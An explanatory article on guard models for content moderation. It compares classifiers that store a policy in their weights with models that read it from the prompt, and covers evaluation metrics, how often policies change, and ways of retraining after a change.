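# Prompted general models and specialized guards when safety policies change

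## Guards, safety policies and where the policy is stored

A guard is a model that decides whether content, or an exchange with a chatbot, breaks a safety policy. The policy is the written rules, definitions and exceptions that set out what a platform or company forbids. Social networks use guards to check posts. Companies that operate chatbots use them to check the user's message before the chatbot answers, and the reply before it reaches the user. Some companies also use guards internally. The French company Mistral built its guard, Shieldstral, partly to moderate its assistant Vibe and partly to screen the datasets it uses to fine-tune its own models, according to Ponak in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*.

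What goes in is text, sometimes with an image. What comes out varies more. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards that Qwen (2025) released in September of that year, gives one of three verdicts (safe, controversial or unsafe) and names a category of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, among them violence, self-harm and copyright violation. Shieldstral returns a single number. As *Shieldstral* (2026) describes it, the input contains a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and the output depends only on the raw scores that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" as its next word. If those scores are z_yes and z_no, the result is

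s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and rises as "yes" becomes likelier. Models that return probabilities over fixed answers in this way, and generate no text, go by the name of decision models. At the other extreme is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guards that write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, so that a person can check how the model got there.

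A verdict is still only a label. Whoever runs the platform chooses whether "unsafe" leads to deletion, a warning or a human reviewer.

### One rule, stored two ways

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) mentions a discussion forum for players of a video game. Such a forum's policy might contain the rule "Do not explain how to cheat in the game."

The older way to enforce the rule stores it in the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Moderators label thousands of past posts as violations or not, and training changes the weights until the model's answers match the labels. When a new post arrives, the model receives only the post. It never sees the written rule about cheating and can only infer it from the labels used in training. If the moderators were lenient about jokes, the guard will probably be lenient about them too, regardless of the written rule.

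The newer approach puts the policy in the prompt. For every decision, the model receives the policy text along with the post and uses the policy to judge the post. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study from Spotify, compares this approach with the older pipeline, in which people label examples according to the guidelines and a model is trained on those labels. In the newer pipeline, the guidelines go directly into the prompt without first being turned into a labeled dataset.

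Now the forum adds an exception: "Cheats for single-player mode are fine." A post that gives the code for unlimited ammunition in the solo campaign was a violation under the old policy but is acceptable under the new one. An item whose correct label changes in this way is a label flip. If the rule is stored in the guard's weights, the guard will keep flagging the post until someone relabels the affected examples and retrains it. Palla and colleagues note that relabeling old data after a revision is often impractical. If the rule is in the prompt, the forum's staff only have to add the six-word exception, but the addition may fail to change the right decisions or may change others. Palla and colleagues also point out that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can shift a model's answers, and that a prompt has no large set of labeled examples to average out such effects.

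It can be hard to tell from the outside where a guard's policy is stored. Qwen3Guard's prompt lists categories, as a written policy would, but Qwen fixed their meanings by training the model on more than 1.19 million labeled samples. *OwlSight* (2026) put its own criteria into a custom category for Llama Guard 4, a guard from Meta, but used Qwen3Guard with its taxonomy unchanged. Published classifications also disagree about IBM's Granite Guardian. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the models that take a policy as a prompt, while *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts it with those trained on a fixed set of risks. Some recent guards are designed to combine the two approaches. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with a built-in default policy of 27 secondary categories, which an operator can narrow, extend or replace at the time of use.

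A more dependable test is to change the meaning of the policy text and see whether the guard's decisions change with it. Steerability is how far a guard's decisions change when, and only when, the meaning of the policy changes. Zentropi, a company that sells guards, has built a benchmark for it. In Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), Llama Guard 4 scores 0.045 on this benchmark, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scores 0.777. On this evidence, what an operator writes in Llama Guard 4's slot for custom policy text makes almost no difference to its decisions.

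### Size is a separate question

A guard model's size and generality don't determine where its policy is stored. Small specialized models and large general ones can each have a policy trained into their weights or read it from the prompt. Discussions of guards often conflate the two issues by contrasting a small, rigid classifier with a large, flexible language model.

Small models can take their policy from the prompt. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights), few enough to run on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that takes the operator's policy as input and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards to apply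 user-written policies, and the smallest has 0.6 billion parameters. Conversely, OpenAI's omni-moderation service is based on GPT-4o, a large general model, but Chakrabarti and colleagues list its policies as pre-defined.

In Zentropi's steerability scores, a model's size is only loosely related to how closely it follows the policy text. Zentropi's own small guard, CoPE-B-S1, scores 0.766, just below GPT-5.4 and above both the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b (0.724) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (0.516). Zentropi wrote the benchmark and sells CoPE-B-S1, so the order near the top deserves some suspicion. But the gap between the top models and Llama Guard 4, which at 12 billion parameters is four times the size of Shieldstral, is too wide for this conflict of interest to explain.

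Fixed-taxonomy guards, policy-following guards and prompted general models are all in common use. The first two are specialized guards, meaning models fine-tuned for guarding. The training labels of a fixed-taxonomy guard set its harm categories. A policy-following guard is trained to apply whatever policy text it receives (Mistral used about 54 million examples for Shieldstral). A prompted general model is an ordinary language model with the policy in its prompt and no training for guarding.

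| Option | Where the policy sits | What a new rule requires | A current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-taxonomy guard | Weights | New labels and retraining | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Policy-following guard | Prompt | An edit to the text | Shieldstral, 3 billion parameters |
| Prompted general model | Prompt | An edit to the text | GPT-6 Luna |

GPT-6 Luna is a general model that OpenAI also offers as a decision model, through a service described in OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). It returns a probability for any yes/no question. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) asked it whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned 0.0. A forum could just as easily ask it whether a post explains how to cheat.

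Fixed-taxonomy guards are the oldest of the three, but developers still release them. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that only detects images of child sexual abuse. Few platforms will want to redefine that category from month to month.

### Measuring a guard on ten posts

Suppose the forum tests a guard on ten posts. Four break the cheating rule, and the guard assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.30. The six harmless posts get 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05.

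To turn probabilities into verdicts the forum needs a decision threshold, the score at or above which it flags a post. At 0.50 the guard flags five posts, three of them violations. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of violations that the guard flags, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

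which comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a guard can't earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Violations among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

F1 is the same in all three rows, but the forum's users would notice the difference at once. At 0.75, the guard flags no innocent posters but misses half the cheats. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every cheat, but half of the flags are wrong. A threshold of 0.60 gives a higher F1 than all three, at 0.75, but the forum could discover this only by testing it on labeled posts. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model scores every failure at 0.40 and every sound item at 0.10.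 These scores separate the two groups perfectly, but the usual default threshold of 0.50 catches none of the failures.

That model ranks items well but is badly calibrated. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70 percent of the posts it scores around 0.70 should be violations. In the forum's test, the five posts scoring above 0.50 average 0.74, and 60 percent of them are violations. This hints at overconfidence, though ten posts are far too few to establish it. Good calibration on one site may not carry over to another, since every platform has its own mix of content. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) concludes that no universal calibration for classifiers exists.

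All these measures assume correct labels, and a label is correct only relative to a policy. An operator of Qwen3Guard can count its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a public collection of labeled prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.4 percent in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to a chatbot, the order reverses, with 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The order reverses with the same weights because the people who labeled each collection drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Qwen's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark, which an operator can choose only with labeled examples.

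### The claim at issue

The claim to test is that a team whose policy changes often should keep the policy as text instead of training it into a classifier. A small policy-following guard also takes its policy as text, so the choice of a large prompted model needs a separate argument, although people often infer it from this claim.

The most obvious reason to put the policy in the prompt is speed. OpenAI reports that it can update the policies of its internal guard, Safety Reasoner, in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model under strict rules and adjusts the rules as it learns what the real risks are, which would be hard if each adjustment required a training run.

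A model that reads its policy as text can also apply a new rule without waiting for labeled examples. A classifier needs thousands of them, and few exist when someone first writes a rule against a new kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues add that an auditor can look up the written clause behind a decision, which is impossible when the policy is stored in weights.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run over all of a platform's content. Retraining a classifier may be the better choice when a policy stays the same long enough to collect those examples.

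Models may also fail to apply written policies faithfully. Zhang and colleagues gave models conversations along with policies averaging about twenty rules, and asked for the exact set of rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the fifteen models they tested, got the whole set right in 54.0 percent of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3 percent when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9 percent when the policy used an invented vocabulary. Exact match is a harsh standard, because a guard that judged each of twenty rules correctly 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get the full set right in only about 54 percent of cases. By the same arithmetic, 12.9 percent corresponds to roughly one wrong judgment in every ten rules, which is still poor. However, few real amendments replace a policy's whole vocabulary. A forum that adds an exception for single-player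 cheats is closer to the test with exceptions and conditions, where the words are ordinary and the difficulty lies in how the rules interact.

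## Working out what a policy change demands of a guard

People who sell guards say that policies change incessantly. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) writes that policies must change "constantly" and that enforcement then lags behind the new policy for months. Willner knows the work, having headed trust and safety at OpenAI, but as a co-founder of Zentropi he also has a product to sell. Published records suggest that policies change less often, though they probably miss many changes.

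### How often policies change, and why

The longest record covers terms of use, the contracts that users accept when they join a platform. *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* (Ireland and Beelen, 2026) describes a collection of 861 versions from fifty platforms between 1999 and 2025. On average, a platform revised its terms 1.42 times a year. Some revisions kept nearly all of the old text and others were major rewrites. But terms of use also cover payment, liability and other matters that guards don't enforce, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often content rules change.

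OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists fourteen dated revisions from February 2021 to October 2026, or about two and a half a year. Nine fall in 2021 and 2022, and the pace has since dropped to roughly one a year. Several would not have affected a guard. The November 2022 revision, for instance, ended a requirement that developers register their applications. Small communities show a similar pattern. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) collected the rules of Reddit forums every week or two and found that many edits only changed punctuation or capitalization, while a few added new rules.

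A public policy changes perhaps once or twice a year, and only some of those changes alter any verdicts. The internal policy that moderators apply may change much more often. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe platforms' instructions for frontline reviewers as exacting codes that try to cover an ever-growing number of edge cases, and platforms mostly keep these codes private. OpenAI's habit of launching a model under strict rules and then adjusting them would not show up in a public changelog either. A team deciding between guards should therefore count its own internal revisions over the past year. The public record is at least improving. The Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen now covers AI services as well as social networks, and since November 2025 a collection run with Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day.

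New harms prompt many of the revisions. According to *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), Twitter adopted rules against COVID-19 misinformation in 2020 and a "crisis misinformation" policy in 2022. *To Act or React* (2019) links Reddit's October 2017 ban on inciting violence to a murder charge against a prolific user of one of its political forums. Rijo's *Pinterest users who abuse AI tools can lose accounts from November 12* (2026) reports that Pinterest added 17 banned uses of its AI tools, including jailbreaking and scraping, effective November 12, 2026. Law also prompts revisions. OpenAI revised its policies in January 2025 to clarify what applicable laws prohibit, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cites regulatory developments among its reasons, along with user feedback and new product capabilities.

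Sometimes a policy's owner reverses its earlier rules. On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Schneider (2025) compared the old and new texts line by line in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. Meta dropped bans on comparing certain groups to filth, disease or household objects, and on calls to exclude people from some spaces by sex or gender. It also added new permissions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old restrictions on topics like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse".

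Companies also differ in how much notice they give before a policy change. Anthropic published its 2025 update on August 15, and it took effect on September 15. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its latest revision. Meta's rewrite took effect the day it appeared. A company's own enforcement team presumably hears about a change before the public does, but a developer who builds on someone else's platform may get a month's notice or less.

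### What an unchanged guard can absorb

The operator of a fixed-taxonomy guard may be able to move the decision threshold, ignore a category, or edit the category text in the prompt, all without changing the weights. Not every guard offers all three options. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare image and text guards and report that Llama Guard's operators can exempt any of its 14 categories but must retrain it for structural changes. For ShieldGemma, Google's six-category guard, they list prompt and threshold changes.

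*Llama Guard* (2023), Meta's paper on the first version, presents the prompt more optimistically. An operator with a different policy can put its category names in the prompt, with or without descriptions, and add two to four examples per category, including safe items that look unsafe. Chakrabarti and colleagues class Llama Guard 4 as promptable, but not as a model built to take a policy as input, and ShieldGemma's policies as pre-defined. These descriptions are compatible, because both guards accept edited text. However, Llama Guard 4's near-zero steerability score is a reason to treat edits to category text as an experiment. The threshold and the category filter are more dependable because they work on the guard's output and don't require it to interpret anything new.

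How far these adjustments go depends on the kind of change.

Some policy changes call for a stricter or looser threshold. A forum that used to tolerate borderline insults and now wants them removed can lower the score at which it flags a post or, with Qwen3Guard, count "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. This works only if borderline posts get middling scores. A guard's score reflects its confidence that a post is a violation, not how severe the violation is. A mild insult in plain words may score higher than a veiled death threat, in which case a lower threshold catches the wrong posts first.

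When a policy drops a whole category, such as copyright, the operator can discard every verdict that names it. But if the guard names only one category per item, this also lets through a pirated video that contains a threat if the guard labeled it "copyright". The larger difficulty is that real policies rarely drop a whole category. According to Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025), Meta's 2025 rewrite removed some prohibitions entirely and made new exceptions to others. Fortune (2025) reported that slurs and Holocaust denial stayed forbidden. If the guard has a single category for hate, the operator must either ignore it and let slurs through or keep it and go on flagging posts that Meta now allows.

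When a policy adds an exception, the guard's output seldom contains the distinction needed to apply it. For example, Meta's new rules allow people to argue for excluding others from military, police and teaching jobs because of their sexual orientation, if the argument is based on religious belief. A verdict of "hate" doesn't show whether the speaker's argument was religious. The only adjustment left is to edit the category text, and the doubts about that method apply fully here. Removing an exception is no easier, because the guard was trained on labels that marked the excepted content as harmless.

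Some exceptions depend on facts that the message doesn't contain. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids breaking into computer systems but allows security research with the authorization of the system's owner. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) introduces approval requirements for companies that resell access to its models. Nobody can tell from a chat message whether such permission exists. The operator has to supply that fact, for example from a list of approved customers, because neither retraining the guard nor improving its prompt will provide it.

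Some policy changes add a category. When Reddit banned transactions involving certain goods, it closed forums such as r/GunDeals that had operated openly. A guard trained on the earlier labels would have learned to allow offers to sell guns. No threshold or filter can give a guard a category it lacks, so it needs either new category text or retraining. A neighboring category may catch some of the new violations by accident.

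**A concept redefined.** The category keeps its name, but its content changes. Reddit extended "involuntary pornography" to include deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of real people). Anthropic used to forbid all lobbying and campaign content and now forbids only uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A guard for the old rule could classify by topic, but the new rule depends on purpose and method, so a guard that recognizes campaign leaflets is little help in telling honest ones from deceptive ones. Redefinition can also change how content is categorized without changing the yes/no verdict. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company stopped counting phishing as spam in its enforcement reports from the third quarter of 2023, after a change in its policy. Phishing was presumably still prohibited, but a guard that kept labeling it as spam would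 have distorted the statistics for both.

Many revisions change only the wording, so they belong to none of these kinds. Anthropic rewrote its section on law enforcement in 2025 and stated that the rewrite did not change what it allows. A fixed-taxonomy guard needs no attention after such a rewrite, but a guard that takes its policy from the prompt needs to be checked because it is sensitive to wording.

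### A bound on the new error rate

Before choosing a remedy, an operator can work out how much damage the change would do if the guard stayed as it is. A first estimate needs only e, the guard's error rate under the old policy, and d, the share of items whose correct label flips.

Each item falls into one of four groups. If the guard was right and the label stays, it is still right. If it was wrong and the label stays, it is still wrong. If it was right and the label flips, it becomes wrong. And if it was wrong and the label flips, it becomes right, by luck. Write m for the share of items in the last group. The old errors that remain amount to e − m, the new ones to d − m, and the new error rate is

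e′ = e + d − 2m.

The overlap m can't be negative, and it can't exceed e or d. Setting m to zero gives the worst case, d + e. Setting it to the smaller of the two gives the best, which is the difference between them. So

|d − e| ≤ e′ ≤ d + e.

A guard that errs on 5 percent of items will err on between 5 and 15 percent after a policy change that flips 10 percent. If the flips are independent of the old errors, their overlap m is e × d, or 0.5 percent of items, and the new error rate is 14 percent. The rate stays at 5 percent only if the new policy makes all of the guard's old errors correct. A guard that was always somewhat too strict can come close to this when its owner tightens the rules.

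Data from Piao and colleagues show how large d can get. People labeled the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, ranging from one that permits all expression to one that forbids a kiss. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0 to 59 percent. Since the most permissive policy counts nothing as unsafe, exactly 59 percent of labels flip between the two extremes. A guard that labeled every image correctly under the most permissive policy would be wrong on 59 percent of them under the strictest if its labels stayed the same. The researchers designed both extremes to defy common sense, and an ordinary amendment flips far fewer labels.

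To estimate d, the operator labels a random sample of recent content under both versions of the policy and counts the disagreements. The sample must be large if flips are rare. If the true share is 0.5 percent, 10,000 items will contain about 50 flips, and the estimate will usually fall between 0.36 and 0.64 percent. The operator can save labor by sampling only content that could flip. For a change to a drug rule, the operator might sample only posts that mention a drug, then multiply the result by their share of all posts. The bound also assumes that users keep posting the same things, which becomes less true once they have read the new rules.

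### A forum bans dosage advice

A forum much larger than the one for gamers might get 1,000,000 posts a day. Version 1 of its drug policy forbids buying and selling, and 2 percent of posts, or 20,000, break it. The guard has a recall of 90 percent, so it catches 18,000 of them and misses 2,000. If it also flags 2,000 harmless posts, its precision is 90 percent too.

Version 2 also bans advice on doses. Such posts make up another 0.5 percent of traffic, or 5,000 a day, and the guard misses every one because its training labels treated them as harmless. The last column of the table shows the opposite kind of change, in which the forum allows cannabis posts instead of banning dose advice. Cannabis posts are 5,000 of the 20,000 old violations, and the guard flags them as often as the other old violations.

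| Per day | Version 1 | Version 2, dosage advice banned | Alternative, cannabis allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Violations flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 | 13,500 |
| Violations missed | 2,000 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| Recall | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Under version 2, recall falls from 90 to 72 percent, while accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, falls by half a percentage point. A dashboard that tracked only accuracy would barely show the decline. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a guard that never flagged a post would score 97.5 percent under version 2.

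In the bound, e is 0.4 percent and d is 0.5 percent, so the new error rate must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 percent. The guard's new error rate is 0.9 percent, the maximum, because none of the dosage posts were among its old errors. It could not have reached the minimum, because the policy only got stricter. Old violations are still violations, so the 2,000 misses remain errors, and only the 2,000 false alarms can become correct verdicts. Even if every false alarm had been a dosage post, the unchanged guard would have had an error rate of 0.5 percent and a recall of 80 percent.

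The direction of the change also determines where the new errors are. When the forum allows cannabis, all the new mistakes are among the 20,000 posts the guard flags each day. Reviewers who check 100 flagged posts will find about 32 false alarms where they used to find 10, and users will complain. When the forum bans dosage advice, the new mistakes are scattered among the 980,000 posts the guard doesn't flag, which nobody reviews. A check of 1,000 of these would find about seven violations, up from two, and that difference is easy to mistake for chance. When the forum tightens its rules, it therefore has to search for misses rather than wait for complaints.

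Lowering the threshold takes a minute, but it would flag harmless posts along with the dosage advice. If the guard gave dosage posts the same spread of scores as harmless ones, the forum could catch half of the 5,000 dosage posts only by flagging half of the harmless posts too, about 487,500 a day. In practice, the guard probably gives dosage posts higher scores than posts about gardening, since they share a vocabulary with drug sales. But posts from people in recovery and warnings about overdoses also share that vocabulary, so a lower threshold would flag those too.

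## Retraining a classifier for the new policy

Since the forum banned dosage advice, its guard has missed 5,000 more violations a day. If the policy is stored in the guard's weights, the forum has to retrain the guard. Getting labels that match the new rule takes longer than the training run and can take months, so most attempts to reduce the work of retraining either use fewer labels or get them from a machine.

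### From the new rule to a working guard

Retraining starts with the labeling guide, the instructions annotators use to apply the policy. "No advice on doses" doesn't make clear whether the ban covers a nurse's answer about safe amounts of paracetamol, or a warning that a certain amount is lethal. If the guide doesn't cover such cases, annotators will label them differently. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, where annotators labeled German TikTok comments by whether they were hostile to immigrants. When this was a single question, agreement was little better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then asked two yes/no questions instead, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays those groups negatively, and counted a comment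 as hostile only if both answers were yes. Agreement rose to a moderate level, which is about normal for hate speech.

Next the forum needs examples of the new violation. Dosage advice makes up 0.5 percent of its traffic, so a random sample of 100,000 posts contains about 500 cases. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowd workers about 8.3 cents per label, and at that price the 500 cases would cost $8,300 to find. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who work on offensive advertisements at Google, also describe violations that are rare and human labels that are expensive. The usual remedy is to filter posts before labeling them. If one in ten posts that mention a drug gives dosage advice, the forum can find its 500 cases among 5,000 posts, for $415. But a filter finds only the vocabulary it contains, so the guard's training data may lack the slang that the filter missed. *Preserving Integrity in Online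 Social Networks* (2020) cites "caravandals", a term of abuse for migrants that enforcement systems didn't recognize when it appeared in 2019.

The old training data also needs relabeling, because it contains dosage posts labeled "harmless". Suppose it consists of 100,000 random posts, about 500 of which give dosage advice. If the forum adds 500 new dosage posts labeled as violations and leaves the old labels alone, half of its dosage examples will contradict the other half. A model that fits this data well will score dosage posts near 0.5, so small differences in wording will decide which of them it flags. If scores bunch in the middle for the new category but stay well separated for the others, that is a sign of stale labels. If the test set has the same stale labels, correct flags on dosage posts will count as false alarms, and a guard that has learned the new rule will look worse than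 one that hasn't.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how long expert labeling takes at Meta. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Training expert reviewers to apply it takes about two months, and they then produce a few hundred labels a week. Labels often need several rounds of correction, each adding several weeks. At 300 labels a week, 3,000 labels take ten weeks. With the reviewers' training and one round of correction, the forum would wait about five months. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand also raises the labeling cost at least tenfold.

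A five-month delay is tolerable for a rule that changes every other year. But Google made 35 updates to its advertising policies in 2025, according to Search Engine Land, or about one every ten days. Most presumably concerned different rules, but two or three that affected the same classifier would leave it out of date for most of the year.

Compute is cheap by comparison. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose sharply once the run reached 2.4 billion tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and leveled off by 4.8 billion. Their software processed up to 4,600 tokens per second on each graphics processor. At that speed, the 2.4-billion-token run takes about 145 processor-hours, or 18 hours on eight processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, this costs about $435, not counting failed runs or any second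 model used for grading. The classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained are far smaller and should need only a small fraction of this compute.

After training, the forum has to reset the decision threshold, because a retrained model distributes its scores differently. This can be difficult with models that reason before they answer. Their reasoning usually determines the verdict before they state it, so nearly all scores lie close to 0 or 1 and moving the threshold has little effect. On one of Meta's tasks, the model could catch only 5 percent of violations at 90 percent precision. When Liu and colleagues had it give a first verdict, answer several narrower questions about the content, and then give a final verdict, recall at the same precision rose to 59 percent.

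Before the new guard replaces the old one, the forum checks it on held-out posts, category by category. Large platforms may have to repeat the whole procedure, since *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* notes that one policy change can require retraining several classifiers. In 2020, the paper described three options for such a platform: apply the new policy late, apply it quickly and make mistakes, or rely heavily on human reviewers.

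### Training on a few hundred labels

In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023), Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed avoiding the long labeling phase by training very few parameters. Their method, prompt-tuning, keeps a large language model's weights fixed and trains only a few vectors placed in front of its input. For PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, these vectors contained 81,920 numbers. Because training adjusts so few numbers, it needs less labeled data.

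On offensive messages that people had written to fool a classifier, PaLM reached an F1 of 0.77 after training on 80 examples, while BERT, a much smaller model, reached 0.67 after training on 24,000. But with 80 examples, PaLM scored slightly lower than BERT on plainly offensive messages (0.87 against 0.88) and trailed it on some labels for news comments, such as "dismissive". With 2,000 examples, PaLM beat BERT on every dataset where the paper compares them. Size mattered a great deal when examples were scarce. T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, scored only 0.18 on the adversarial messages after training on 80 examples, but it outperformed BERT after 500 and reached 0.91 after 2,000.

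Mozes and colleagues argued that a small organization could now adapt a classifier to a new policy within a day. But this takes more labeling than the figure of 80 examples suggests. Half of the examples were violations, and the forum would have to read about 8,000 posts to find 40 dosage posts by random sampling. In the experiments on offensive dialogue and news comments, the researchers also used 500 more labeled examples to choose which version of the trained vectors to keep.

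Google's advertising team tried to reduce the number of expert labels it needed by choosing more carefully which ads to have labeled. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes the procedure. A language model first labels a large set of ads using a prompt, such as a definition of clickbait. The team then groups the "clickbait" ads and the "benign" ads into clusters, looks for places where clusters of the two kinds overlap, and picks pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels for experts to label. The team splits the expert labels at random into fine-tuning and evaluation sets, and repeats the cycle until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

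The team measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that chance alone would produce. The correction matters for rare violations. Two raters who each flag 5 percent of ads at random agree on 90.5 percent of them, so an impressive-looking agreement of 95 percent gives a kappa of only 0.47.

| Model and task | κ after 100,000 crowd labels | κ after about 250 to 450 expert labels | κ between experts |
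|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with the 100,000 other labels. The larger one improved by 55 to 65 percent with the expert labels but still performed well below the experts. In these experiments the training set shrank by a factor of 220 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no accuracy figures.

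It isn't clear that the choice of examples produced the gain. The expert labels were more accurate than the crowd's, which agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41, and about 40 percent of the selected ads were violations, compared with 5 percent of the crowd's ads. Without a comparison group of randomly chosen ads labeled by experts, we can't separate these effects. Hakimi and colleagues ran such a comparison with four other selection methods, and none reliably beat random choice. A language model had already narrowed their pool to comments about immigration, which may have left little room for further selection to help. For the forum, that suggests filtering for drug posts first and putting the rest of the effort into label quality.

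Reinforcement learning gets more out of each label. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the model writes several answers about the same post, each with its own reasoning and verdict. Each answer i receives a reward R_i, and training makes the answer more or less likely according to

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If three of four answers are right and earn 1 while the fourth earns 0, the right ones get about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A single label thus tells the model which of its own lines of reasoning to prefer. The prompt also includes the policy text, so the model doesn't have to infer the rule from the labels alone.

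On three of Meta's moderation tasks, models trained this way on a few hundred examples (200 on one task, 661 on another) often matched or beat models given ordinary supervised training on tens of thousands of labels. On one task, Liu and colleagues kept only the posts on which six trial answers disagreed. Training on these 61 posts gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set of 677. The formula helps explain why so few are enough. When all answers to a post are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the post. The reported subset sizes don't quite add up, and one task is weak evidence for a hundredfold reduction in labels. Liu and colleagues applied the filter to posts that already had labels, but disagreement can be measured before anyone labels a post, so an operator could perhaps send experts only the posts on which the trial answers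 disagree.

The method needs fewer labels but more engineering. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model learned to skip the reasoning and guess the label, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The researchers added rewards for length and for the quality of the reasoning, which another model often graded. On one task this raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Results also depend heavily on the settings. Recall at 90 percent precision rose from 18 to 81 percent when the researchers increased the number of samples per training update from 128 to 1,024. A forum without machine-learning staff could easily get the lower result and conclude that the method doesn't work.

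### Letting a large model write the labels

A team can instead have a large language model produce many labels from the policy text. Training a small model on a larger model's labels is called distillation. Hakimi and colleagues compared distillation with human labeling by training four small classifiers on 3,800 crowd labels, on GPT-5.2's labels for the same comments, and on GPT-5.2's labels for a pool of nearly 25,000 comments. They scored the classifiers against human majority votes using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

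| Training labels | Labeling cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |

A label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent, roughly one-eightieth of the price of a human label, and the larger set produced the best result for three of the four classifiers. GPT-5.2 marked 30.2 percent of the pool as hostile when given one broad question, but only 21.8 percent when given the two questions that had helped the human annotators. The lower figure almost exactly matches the share in the human-labeled test set.

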